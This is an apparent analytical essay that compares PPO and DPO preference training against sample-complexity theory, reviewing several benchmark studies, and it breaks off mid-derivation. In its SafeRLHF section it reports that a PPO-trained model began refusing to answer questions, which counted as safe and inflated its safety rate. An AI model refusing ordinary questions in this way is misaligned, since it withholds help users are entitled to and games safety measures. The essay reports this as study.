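# Do measured performance gaps between PPO and DPO match statistical theory?

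## Two ways to learn from human comparisons, and what a theory can predict about them

A language model trained only on large quantities of text can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions helpfully or write the summary a reader would want. Developers therefore train it further, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good responses. They then train it on comparisons. For each one, a labeler, who may be a person or another model, reads a prompt with two candidate responses and marks the better one. Comparisons are appealing largely because judging two answers is often easier than writing an excellent one.

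Two methods dominate this last stage. Two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a separate network, the reward model, to the comparisons. It then trains the language model, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, skips the reward model and fits the language model to the comparisons in one step.

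DPO is simpler than PPO and takes less compute, but it is less clear whether it performs as well. Benchmark studies have found gaps in both directions. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO ahead, while Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found PPO ahead by 0.7 points on average. Theorists have proved results about how good a policy each method can learn from a given number of comparisons. If those results apply to the benchmarks, they should account for the gaps. Otherwise the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the optimizer, the implementation, or information that only one method had.

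### From comparisons to a policy

A language model can be treated as a policy $\pi(y\mid x)$, which assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Preference training starts from the SFT model, which also serves as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The data are $n$ triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, each containing a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

Both methods rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden true reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that one response beats another with probability

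$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probability that a labeler prefers one response to another.

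Two-stage RLHF estimates the reward by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

This is logistic regression on reward differences. In practice the reward model often starts as a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Call the fitted reward $\hat r$. The second stage looks for the policy that solves

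$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big(\hat r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on.

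This problem has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, define

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

For a single prompt, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi_r$. So the best policy is $\pi_r$, the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of reward divided by $\beta$. For example, if a prompt has two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference policy picks each with equal probability, then the best policy picks A 73% of the time at $\beta=1$ and more than 99.99% of the time at $\beta=0.1$.

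Computing $Z(x)$ in the formula requires summing over every text the model could write, so PPO approaches the optimum by trial and error instead. The current policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the trainer subtracts the penalty $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for that response. The update then raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected score. The updated policy writes the next batch, and the cycle repeats.

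### DPO as the same model with the reward substituted out

Solving the closed form for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Now put the true reward and its optimal policy $\pi^*$ into the Bradley–Terry model. The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference. What remains predicts the comparisons from the policy alone, and maximum likelihood can then fit a policy $\pi_\theta$ just as it fitted a reward:

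$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the policy's implicit reward. In the example with A and B, labelers prefer A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO can match that difference only by making A $e^{10}$ times as likely as B. Exact two-stage RLHF reaches the same policy.

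Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality, because every reward function equals the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. But the theorem allows that policy to be any probability distribution, and a network of fixed size can represent only some distributions.

Each training pair pushes the winner's log probability up and the loser's down, with weight $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. The weight is close to 0 when the policy already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin and close to 1 when it ranks the pair incorrectly by a wide margin.

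In practice, the methods differ most in the data they train on. DPO uses a fixed set of labeled pairs. PPO trains on responses sampled from its current policy, most of which no labeler saw, so it relies on the reward model to score them correctly. PPO can also train on prompts that have no human labels, as it did in the summarization experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, where DPO did not.

### The quantity in the theorems

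To prove anything about sample size, theorists replace neural networks with simpler objects. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) take finite sets of prompts and responses and describe each prompt-response pair by fixed lists of numbers, its features. A linear reward has the form $r_\omega(x,y)=\omega^\top\phi(x,y)$, with $d_R$ features in $\phi$ and a weight vector $\omega$ to estimate. A log-linear policy has the form

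$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top\psi(x,y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\theta^\top\psi(x,y'))},$$

with $d_P$ features in $\psi$. The two classes fit together neatly. If the reference policy is log-linear, and linear combinations of the policy features can reproduce every reward feature, then the closed-form optimum is log-linear as well, since multiplying exponentials only adds their exponents.

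The closest practical equivalent of a log-linear policy is a network whose inner layers stay frozen while training adjusts the last one. The match is loose because a log-linear policy samples a whole response at once, while a language model samples it token by token.

The yardstick is the suboptimality gap. Write $V(\pi)$ for the expected true reward of a policy. Its gap is

$$G(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi') - V(\pi).$$

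A second version puts the KL penalty back in, and compares $V(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ with the highest value that any policy can reach on that score.

Including the KL term in the gap can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example with A and B at $\beta=1$, a policy that always picks A has a gap of 0 without the KL term and 0.31 with it. The closed-form optimum, which picks A 73% of the time, has a gap of 0.27 without the KL term and 0 with it. More data cannot remove that 0.27, because it comes from keeping the policy near the reference.

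Nika and colleagues report the gap without the KL term and include the loss from regularization as an extra term in the bounds for both methods. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer the regularized gap, arguing that both methods are designed to maximize the regularized objective and that the unregularized gap includes an unavoidable bias. That is a fair reason to use the regularized gap when comparing the methods as estimators. But benchmarks seldom penalize distance from the reference policy, so the unregularized gap is more natural for explaining benchmark scores.

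A typical theorem bounds the gap, with high probability over the draw of the comparisons, by a constant times a rate in the sample size and the dimension. In Nika and colleagues' main results, the rate is $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for two-stage RLHF and $d_P/(\beta n)$ for DPO. These results assume an oracle that solves every optimization problem exactly. Shi and colleagues likewise define the RLHF policy as the exact maximizer for the learned reward, and neither definition involves PPO.

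### What the benchmarks measure instead

Researchers running benchmarks seldom know the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues knew it in one task, where models continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier had generated the preferences. They could therefore plot true reward against KL divergence, which is close to the quantity theorists study. For summaries and dialogue, they asked GPT-4 which of two texts was better and reported win rates.

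A win rate depends on who is judging. In one comparison with PPO's best summaries, DPO's summaries won 47% of the time when GPT-4 judged with a simple prompt, 54% when the prompt also mentioned concision, and 58% when humans judged, so PPO came out ahead only under the simple prompt.

Ivison and colleagues measure something even further from what the theorems cover. They score models on 11 benchmarks that cover grade-school mathematics, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following, and average over categories. These scores need not rise with the reward that the preference labels reflect. For example, a 13-billion-parameter reward model with more varied training data scored 79.8 on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank pairs of responses, while the version with less data scored 61.0. Yet the policy that PPO trained with the higher-scoring reward model averaged 61.6 across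 the 11 benchmarks, and the policy trained with the other averaged 62.2.

The optimizer is the other mismatch. In the sentiment task, Rafailov and colleagues also ran PPO with access to the true reward, and DPO still earned more reward at a given KL divergence. The exact solution to the regularized problem with the true reward has, by construction, the highest reward available at its KL divergence from the reference policy, so PPO did not reach its optimum. A theorem about sample size does not explain that part of the gap.

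### Sign, trend and size

A theory might correctly predict the sign, trend, or size of a gap between two methods. The sign is which method leads. The trend is how the lead changes with the number of comparisons, the dimension, or coverage (how well the data represent the responses of the policies being judged).

The theory mostly can't predict the size of a gap, such as a difference of 0.7 benchmark points, because its bounds hold only up to constants, which can be enormous. In Nika and colleagues' bound for two-stage RLHF, the sampling error is multiplied by $2+e^{2F}+e^{-2F}$, where $F$ caps the length of the weight vector $\omega$. This factor is about 10 when $F=1$ and about 22,000 when $F=5$. The bound also assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model no response can win less than 27% of its comparisons with another. Yet human raters in Rafailov and colleagues' study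 gave PPO with more random sampling only 17% of the wins against PPO's most probable outputs. A wider reward scale would allow that figure but would also require a larger $F$.

Comparing two upper bounds does not establish even the sign of the difference between the methods, because the method with the smaller bound may have the larger gap. For example, if theorems guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 for one method and at most 0.3 for the other, the second method's actual gap may still be 0.01. An upper bound reflects the worst problem in the class and any slack in the proof.

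Nika and colleagues also prove lower bounds of the same order as their upper bounds. But these too are worst-case bounds, and the worst cases differ between the two methods. For RLHF, they use an existing result about the hardest problem in a class, which limits any learner working from the same data, including DPO. For DPO, they construct a special set of policy features.

When reward and policy share the same features, substituting the log-linear formula into the DPO loss gives the reward model's loss, with $\omega$ standing for $\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$, where $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy's parameter vector. Apart from the caps on the length of the parameter vectors, the two exact procedures therefore solve the same regression and return the same policy. Accordingly, Shi and colleagues find no difference in sample complexity in this case. The two published rates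 still differ, so that difference cannot be evidence that either procedure learns a better policy here.

A valid ranking requires an upper bound for one method that falls below a lower bound for the other on the same problem. Shi and colleagues make this comparison for a constructed task in which the policy writes two tokens (the word fragments a model works in) and only a few features affect the reward. Their result establishes which method does better on that task at sample sizes where the one bound falls below the other, but it doesn't establish which does better on a benchmark.

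Even a correct prediction of which method wins is weak evidence for a theory, because there are only two possible answers and a theory with several regimes can usually predict either. Shi and colleagues argue that benchmark studies support the "qualitative trends" in their analysis, though much of the evidence they cite shows only which method won. They attribute DPO's win over PPO in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues to a weak reward model. That may be part of the reason, but it cannot explain why, in the sentiment task, DPO also beat the version of PPO that had the true reward.

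The way a gap changes with sample size tests the theory better than its size at any one point. If a gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, four times as many labels should halve it, whatever the constant in front, provided everything else stays fixed. Checking this requires training both methods at several sample sizes on data from one source. Shi and colleagues come close to this on a small scale, with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons and a 774-million-parameter model, but they compare how well each method recovers the reward, not the resulting policies. The larger study by Ivison and colleagues uses 60,908 comparisons for four of its datasets and 20,465 for the fifth. Because it has only one sample size per dataset, it can't show how the gap changes as $n$ grows.

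## What the benchmark studies measured

Most of the evidence on PPO and DPO comes from three studies published in 2023 and 2024, which disagree about which method performs better. The studies also differ in the information each method could learn from. The theorems assume that both methods learn from only the same $n$ comparisons, so a gap measured when one method had extra information does not test them.

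### Film reviews and summaries

In the film-review task, Rafailov and colleagues made 22 training runs with GPT-2-large, varying how closely each method kept the policy to its reference. DPO outperformed PPO at every KL divergence, even though they trained PPO on the true reward and tried two versions of it, one with off-the-shelf code and one with normalized rewards and better-tuned settings.

Their summarization task used Reddit posts. Both methods started from the same SFT model, a version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and learned from human comparisons that an earlier team had collected on summaries from a similar model. GPT-4 then compared each method's summaries with summaries written by people. At a sampling temperature of 0, where a model always chooses its most probable next token, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. At higher temperatures, where sampling is more random,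 PPO's win rate could fall as far as that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's declined much less. Rafailov and colleagues hardly tuned $\beta$ for DPO, so it may be able to win more than 61% of the time.

Four points is a small difference between two win rates against a common opponent. The direct comparison, in which people preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time, is better evidence. If each of its 272 respondents judged one pair, the margin of error is about six points, which narrowly rules out an even split. Two people judging the same pair agreed 65% of the time, so many of these choices were close.

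The study also includes a baseline without PPO, which samples $N$ summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. DPO's best win rate was higher than this baseline's too, which suggests that the reward model was part of the problem, not just the PPO optimizer. The inference is loose because the best of a limited number of samples is not the exact optimum for that reward model either.

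Rafailov and colleagues then tested the summarization policies on news articles, a kind of text neither had trained on. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time. PPO did worse even though it had also trained on extra, unlabeled Reddit prompts.

There is no such comparison for dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO from Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (HH-RLHF), which contains about 170,000 human comparisons of chatbot replies. For PPO they downloaded a model that others had trained, but they could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B. They therefore used the best of 128 samples as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO did as well or better. This result compares DPO with reranking and leaves open how a well-trained PPO model would have done.

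### Dialogue and safety

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained PPO on HH-RLHF themselves and found the opposite order, with PPO ahead of DPO. They tested the methods on two dialogue datasets and two sets of programming problems. They ran both plain DPO and an iterative version, which has the model write new responses, labels pairs of them automatically, and trains with DPO on those pairs. The cycle can then be repeated.

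| Task and measure | Model | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, score from a separate reward model | Llama 2 7B | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, share of safe responses | Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness | Llama 2 7B | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved | Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
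| APPS, interview problems solved | Code Llama 34B | 10.1% | not run | 9.3% | 18.0% |
| APPS, competition problems solved | Code Llama 34B | 3.9% | not run | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContest, test problems solved | Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On HH-RLHF, PPO and DPO learned from the same human labels. PPO used them to fit a reward model, and a different reward model, not used in training, scored the results. PPO scored 0.107 higher than DPO, and iterative DPO closed a little over 60% of that gap.

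The direct judgments are less decisive. GPT-4 compared responses to 100 test questions, judging each pair twice with the order swapped, and conflicting verdicts counted as ties. PPO beat DPO on 42 questions, lost on 30 and tied on 28. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would occur about one time in five. Human raters preferred PPO to DPO by 45% to 29%, with the rest ties, and to iterative DPO by only 38% to 33%. PPO led on all three measures, which is some evidence that it is better, but the size of its lead over iterative DPO is very uncertain.

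SafeRLHF is a dataset of over 30,000 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues merged the two labels into one preference, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They scored helpfulness and harm with evaluation models that the dataset's creators had released, and measured helpfulness relative to those creators' own chatbot. PPO and DPO scored nearly the same on safety, but PPO scored much higher on helpfulness.

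But those two rows come from different training data. The PPO result comes from the full data. The DPO result is identical to one in the study's ablations (experiments that change one component at a time), where Xu and colleagues had first removed every pair whose two responses had the same safety label. In each remaining pair, a safe response is preferred to an unsafe one. Nothing in that data rewards helpfulness, so it's unsurprising that DPO did not learn it.

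When Xu and colleagues used the filtered pairs for PPO, its helpfulness fell to −8.04 and its safety rate to 94.9%. DPO scored higher on both. They report that the PPO model had begun refusing to answer questions, and refusals always count as safe.

In a fairer comparison from the same ablations, both methods trained on all the pairs and started from the same model, which Xu and colleagues had fine-tuned on safe responses. PPO reached a safety rate of 99.6% and a helpfulness of 4.47, while DPO reached 71.8% and −1.62. The safety gap is about 28 points here, compared with fewer than 4 in the headline table. This is the largest gap in the study that does not depend on extra information, and the one that a theory of learning from comparisons most needs to explain.

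### Code, where PPO had the tests

APPS and CodeContest are collections of programming problems that come with test cases. For APPS, Xu and colleagues let the model submit five programs per problem. For CodeContest, they had it write 1,000 programs per problem, ran these on the public tests, and submitted ten to the hidden tests.

The best-known result from this work is an improvement on CodeContest from 16.4% to 22.4%, but the 16.4% is the score of AlphaCode, a 41-billion-parameter system from 2022. PPO started from the SFT version of Code Llama, which scored 15.2%, so it added 7.2 points. DPO solved no problems, so the gap between PPO and DPO is the full 22.4 points. After a single pass over the data, the DPO model was producing what Xu and colleagues call meaningless code snippets.

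On both code tasks, PPO got test results for the new programs it wrote during training, and DPO did not. On APPS, PPO's reward was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise, with no fitted reward model. Training made up to 16 passes over the problems, and PPO got a correct verdict on each new attempt.

APPS has no preference pairs, so Xu and colleagues had to make some for DPO. They sampled five programs per problem from the starting model and used the tests to sort them into winners and losers. When all five failed, as happened for many problems, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the winner. This setup uses the tests only to label a limited batch of programs.

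On CodeContest, plain DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset rather than on samples from the model being trained. PPO again used the tests as its reward, and iterative DPO again used them to label pairs.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they used the true reward on these tasks, and say that this does not affect their conclusions. This seems right for their practical conclusion, since a developer with test cases can use them directly as PPO's reward, and will probably do better than by turning them into preference pairs. But the $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ rate in the bound for two-stage RLHF describes the error in a reward fitted to $n$ comparisons, and a PPO run that uses the tests as its reward has no such error. Its lead over DPO therefore doesn't show whether a reward model is easier to learn than a policy.

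The tests also don't fit the Bradley–Terry model with the bounded rewards that the theorems assume. A correct program always beats an incorrect one, and under that model a certain win requires an infinite difference in reward.

Unequal information probably does not explain the whole gap, though. Iterative DPO on APPS ended below its own SFT model at all three model sizes Xu and colleagues tried, and on CodeContest it fell from 15.2% to 3.2%. Too little feedback alone would probably leave the policy near its starting point, so a fall that large suggests that training made the policy worse, through either the training pairs or the optimizer.

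PPO was not reliable either. On introductory APPS problems, it scored 5.8 points above SFT with the 34-billion-parameter model and 2.7 points above with the 13-billion version, but 0.6 points below with the 7-billion version. Xu and colleagues also had to adjust PPO's implementation before it beat SFT on APPS. Their claim that PPO surpasses the other methods in all cases is too strong, because it scored below SFT with the 7-billion model and iterative DPO had a slightly higher safety rate on SafeRLHF.

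### One model and five datasets

Ivison and colleagues compared PPO and DPO using the same labels for both. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 2, and used five preference datasets. StackExchange pairs come from votes on question-and-answer sites. In Chatbot Arena, volunteers choose between the answers of two chatbots. HH-RLHF has human labels, and Nectar and UltraFeedback are synthetic. They cut the three larger datasets to the size of UltraFeedback. Chatbot Arena is about a third of that size.

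For each dataset, they trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO against a reward model fitted to the same preference pairs. They scored every policy on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's.

| Preference data | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | −0.2 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
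| Chatbot Arena | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | −0.4 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Mean | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

PPO leads on every dataset, but its lead depends heavily on its 12.1-point safety gain on Chatbot Arena. The mean safety gain of 2.3 comes entirely from that dataset, and the safety difference on the other four averages −0.2. Because the overall average weights the six categories equally, the Chatbot Arena safety gain supplies about 0.4 of PPO's 0.7-point overall lead. Without the safety category, DPO would lead on Chatbot Arena by 0.9.

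The SFT model scored 91.8 on safety, and training on Chatbot Arena lowered that to 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers who labeled the data tend to prefer more toxic answers. If so, the labels reward toxicity, and PPO came out safer because it followed them less closely. PPO may then have done worse than DPO on the reward that the labels reflect, which is the reward the theorems use.

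PPO's advantage over DPO is most consistent in coding, where PPO scored higher on all five datasets. Much of that gap comes from DPO making the model worse at coding. The SFT model scored 45.1, and on average PPO raised this by 1.3 while DPO lowered it by 1.6. DPO's lowest score was 39.0, on Nectar. PPO's advantage in reasoning is less consistent. Most of the mean advantage comes from Nectar, and the other four datasets average +0.3.

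Ivison and colleagues noticed that the PPO models were much more likely to write out their steps on mathematics and reasoning problems, even without examples showing them how. They suspect this explains the gain in reasoning. Such a change is hard to relate to a bound on expected reward.

DPO scored higher than PPO on truthfulness for four of the five datasets. On instruction following, the average gap between them was only 0.1 points. PPO led by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model judges the answers, and usually led on the original AlpacaEval. It must therefore have done worse than DPO on IFEval, the category's only other benchmark, which checks mechanically whether an answer obeys constraints such as a minimum length.

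Ivison and colleagues report that PPO's average improvement is significant at $p<0.05$ in a two-tailed paired t-test. If the pairs are the five dataset averages, I calculate $t\approx 3.0$ and $p\approx 0.04$ from the table, which is consistent with their result. With five pairs, the t-test relies on the differences being roughly normal. A sign test doesn't make this assumption and gives $p\approx 0.06$, since PPO has the higher average on all five datasets.

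The test also ignores that a second training run might give a different score for the same dataset. Ivison and colleagues report an average of 62.2 for PPO on UltraFeedback in their main comparison and 61.7 in a table on training speed, for what they describe as the same setup. That half-point difference, which hints at how much scores vary between runs, is nearly as large as the average gap between the methods.

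The two methods used the same labels and prompts, but PPO had more text to train on. It generated one new response to each prompt, so on the larger datasets it trained on up to 60,908 responses that no labeler had seen, scored by the reward model. DPO instead made three passes over the labeled pairs. The new responses added no outside judgment, because the reward model was trained on preferences only from those same pairs. They also required a lot of computing. PPO took three days, plus about ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours.

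The methods also used different KL weights, $\beta=0.05$ for PPO and $0.01$ for DPO, each chosen in pilot experiments. This is a sensible way to compare two recipes, but it means the two runs had different regularized optima. The theorems assume that both methods have the same one.

Ivison and colleagues ran the same comparison on a newer base model, Llama 3 8B, which they fine-tuned and then trained on UltraFeedback. PPO averaged 64.9 and DPO 64.1, although a remark in their text reverses the order. The average gap was similar to the earlier one, but this time it came from instruction following, where PPO led by 5.6, while coding scores differed by only 0.3. If PPO had a general advantage in coding, it should have appeared here too.

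HH-RLHF is the only dataset that both Ivison and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used, and they reached different results on how much the choice between PPO and DPO matters. Ivison and colleagues found a difference of 0.1 points, while Xu and colleagues found a clear lead for PPO in the reward score. The studies used different models and sample sizes, and they also measured performance differently. Xu and colleagues used a reward model and pairwise judgments, which resemble the expected reward in the theory. Ivison and colleagues used benchmarks of skills that the HH-RLHF labelers were not judging, such as mathematics, and a method can satisfy labelers better without improving those skills.

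### Comparisons since 2025

GPT-J, Llama 2 and Code Llama are now old models, and many developers have replaced PPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and scores each against the group's average, so it needs no value model. The best matched comparison using newer models is in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025). There, PPO still beat DPO when training began from an SFT model, and GRPO usually beat both.

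Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether models answer open-ended questions better if they first write out a long chain of reasoning. To check whether the answer depended on the algorithm, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with all three methods, with and without the reasoning step. Every method used the same reward model, which others had trained, and the same pool of about 7,500 real user prompts. For DPO, they built the preference pairs from responses sampled from the initial model. Each score below is an average over seven benchmarks of chat, writing, instruction following and knowledge, for models trained without the reasoning step.

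| Starting point | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B with SFT | 34.5 | 36.5 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with SFT | 33.7 | 36.8 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT | 40.0 | 45.5 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT | 34.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without SFT | 6.8 | 23.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B without SFT | 21.6 | 8.3 | 33.5 |

With SFT, PPO led DPO in all four rows and again in all four versions with the reasoning step. The lead ranged from 1.9 to 5.5 points and averaged 3.6. One of the chat benchmarks runs from −100 to 100 while the others run from 0 to 100, so a gain on it counts about double in these averages, and PPO's largest gains were on chat. The 3.6 is therefore not directly comparable to the 0.7 reported by Ivison and colleagues, because the units differ.

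Although the paper gives it little space, this experiment is useful for testing the theory because all three methods took their preferences from the same finished reward model and so shared any error in it. PPO's lead therefore cannot come from estimating the reward better. A difference between $d_R$ and $d_P$ could still matter, because DPO had to fit a policy to a limited set of pairs. The methods also differed in their optimizers and in the responses they used, since PPO and GRPO kept scoring new samples as the policy changed, while DPO's pairs came from the initial model.

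Without SFT, the ranking of PPO and DPO is unstable. The Qwen base model scored 8.3 after PPO, below the 11.9 it scored before training, and 21.6 after DPO. PPO had worked on Llama with the same reward model and prompts, so its failure on Qwen looks like an optimization problem.

IFEval is the recurring exception. In the eight SFT-based comparisons, with and without reasoning, DPO scored above PPO in five and above GRPO in seven. On Llama-3.1-8B without reasoning, DPO scored 51.4, PPO 42.0 and GRPO 36.8, against 50.5 for the SFT model. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which cannot reliably detect whether a response obeyed an instruction such as not to use commas. If they are right, the methods that optimize the reward most strongly lose the most where the reward is wrong. This would also fit the weaker IFEval results that PPO must have had in the study by Ivison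 and colleagues.

Other recent results rank the methods less clearly. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports average scores over eight categories, from mathematics to role-play. PPO scored higher than DPO on SmolLM-3B (4.94 to 4.70) and lower on Llama-3.2-3B (6.23 to 6.45), and the two differed by 0.02 on a third model. GRPO was within 0.1 of DPO on all three. These are weak tests because preference training barely changed the scores. Before this training, SmolLM-3B averaged 4.84, higher than its DPO version.

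The starting model can affect results more than the training method. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses HH-RLHF and measures each model's win rate against its original instruction-tuned version, excluding ties. On Qwen, DPO won 46.9% when it started from that version and 82.0% when it started from an SFT model. But the SFT model already won 79.0% before DPO, so DPO added only three points. The study includes no PPO run. Its "direct reward" baseline, which started from the SFT models, had a lower win rate than DPO on Qwen (73.8% vs. 82.0%) and a higher one on Gemma (75.9% vs. 54.2%).

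Reinforcement learning also still causes practical problems. In *StatLLaMA* (2026), a small project to adapt a language model to statistics, the researchers found GRPO unstable and switched to DPO.

None of these experiments used a model with more than 34 billion parameters, so they do not show whether the ordering holds for the largest models in use in 2026.

### The gaps to explain

The table lists the main gaps and the information each method had. "Same labels" means both methods learned from the same preference pairs, with PPO fitting a reward model to them.

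| Setting | Gap | Did both methods have the same information? |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2-large (Rafailov and colleagues) | DPO earns more reward at equal KL divergence, even against PPO with the true reward | No. PPO had more and still lost |
| Reddit summaries, GPT-J (Rafailov and colleagues) | DPO 61%, PPO 57% against human-written summaries | Same labels, but PPO also had unlabeled prompts |
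| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B (Xu and colleagues) | PPO 0.718, DPO 0.611 in reward score | Same labels |
| SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B, full data and same starting model (Xu and colleagues) | PPO 99.6% safe, DPO 71.8%; helpfulness 4.47 and −1.62 | Same labels |
| APPS, Code Llama 34B, introductory problems (Xu and colleagues) | PPO 44.4%, iterative DPO 34.2% | No. PPO could test every program it wrote; DPO had tests only as labels |
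| CodeContest, Code Llama 34B (Xu and colleagues) | PPO 22.4%, iterative DPO 3.2%, DPO 0.0% | No, for the same reason; plain DPO used only the dataset's own programs |
| Five datasets, Tülu 2 13B (Ivison and colleagues) | PPO ahead by 0.7 on average: coding +2.9, truthfulness −2.5 | Same labels and prompts; PPO added its own responses, scored by its reward model |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with SFT (Bhaskar and colleagues) | PPO ahead by 3.6 on average | Same reward model and prompts; PPO kept scoring new responses |
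| Qwen2.5-7B without SFT (Bhaskar and colleagues) | DPO 21.6, PPO 8.3 | Same reward model and prompts; PPO kept scoring new responses |

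## Why a policy can need more comparisons than a reward model

Two-stage RLHF and DPO solve the same regression when the policy picks a whole response in one step and shares its features with the reward model. But language models write one token at a time, and Shi and colleagues argue that this makes DPO harder. A reward model only has to score finished responses, while a policy also has to learn how promising each unfinished response is. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which DPO needs many more comparisons because of this extra learning. The mechanism is real, but their theorem's conditions are far from those of the benchmarks.

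### The value of an unfinished response

The closed-form optimum reweights whole responses by the exponential of reward divided by $\beta$. A language model has to spread that reweighting over its tokens. Write $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. The optimal policy then chooses each token with probability

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\exp\!\big(q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})/\beta\big),$$

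where the token scores $q^*$ come from a recursion that starts at the end of the response:

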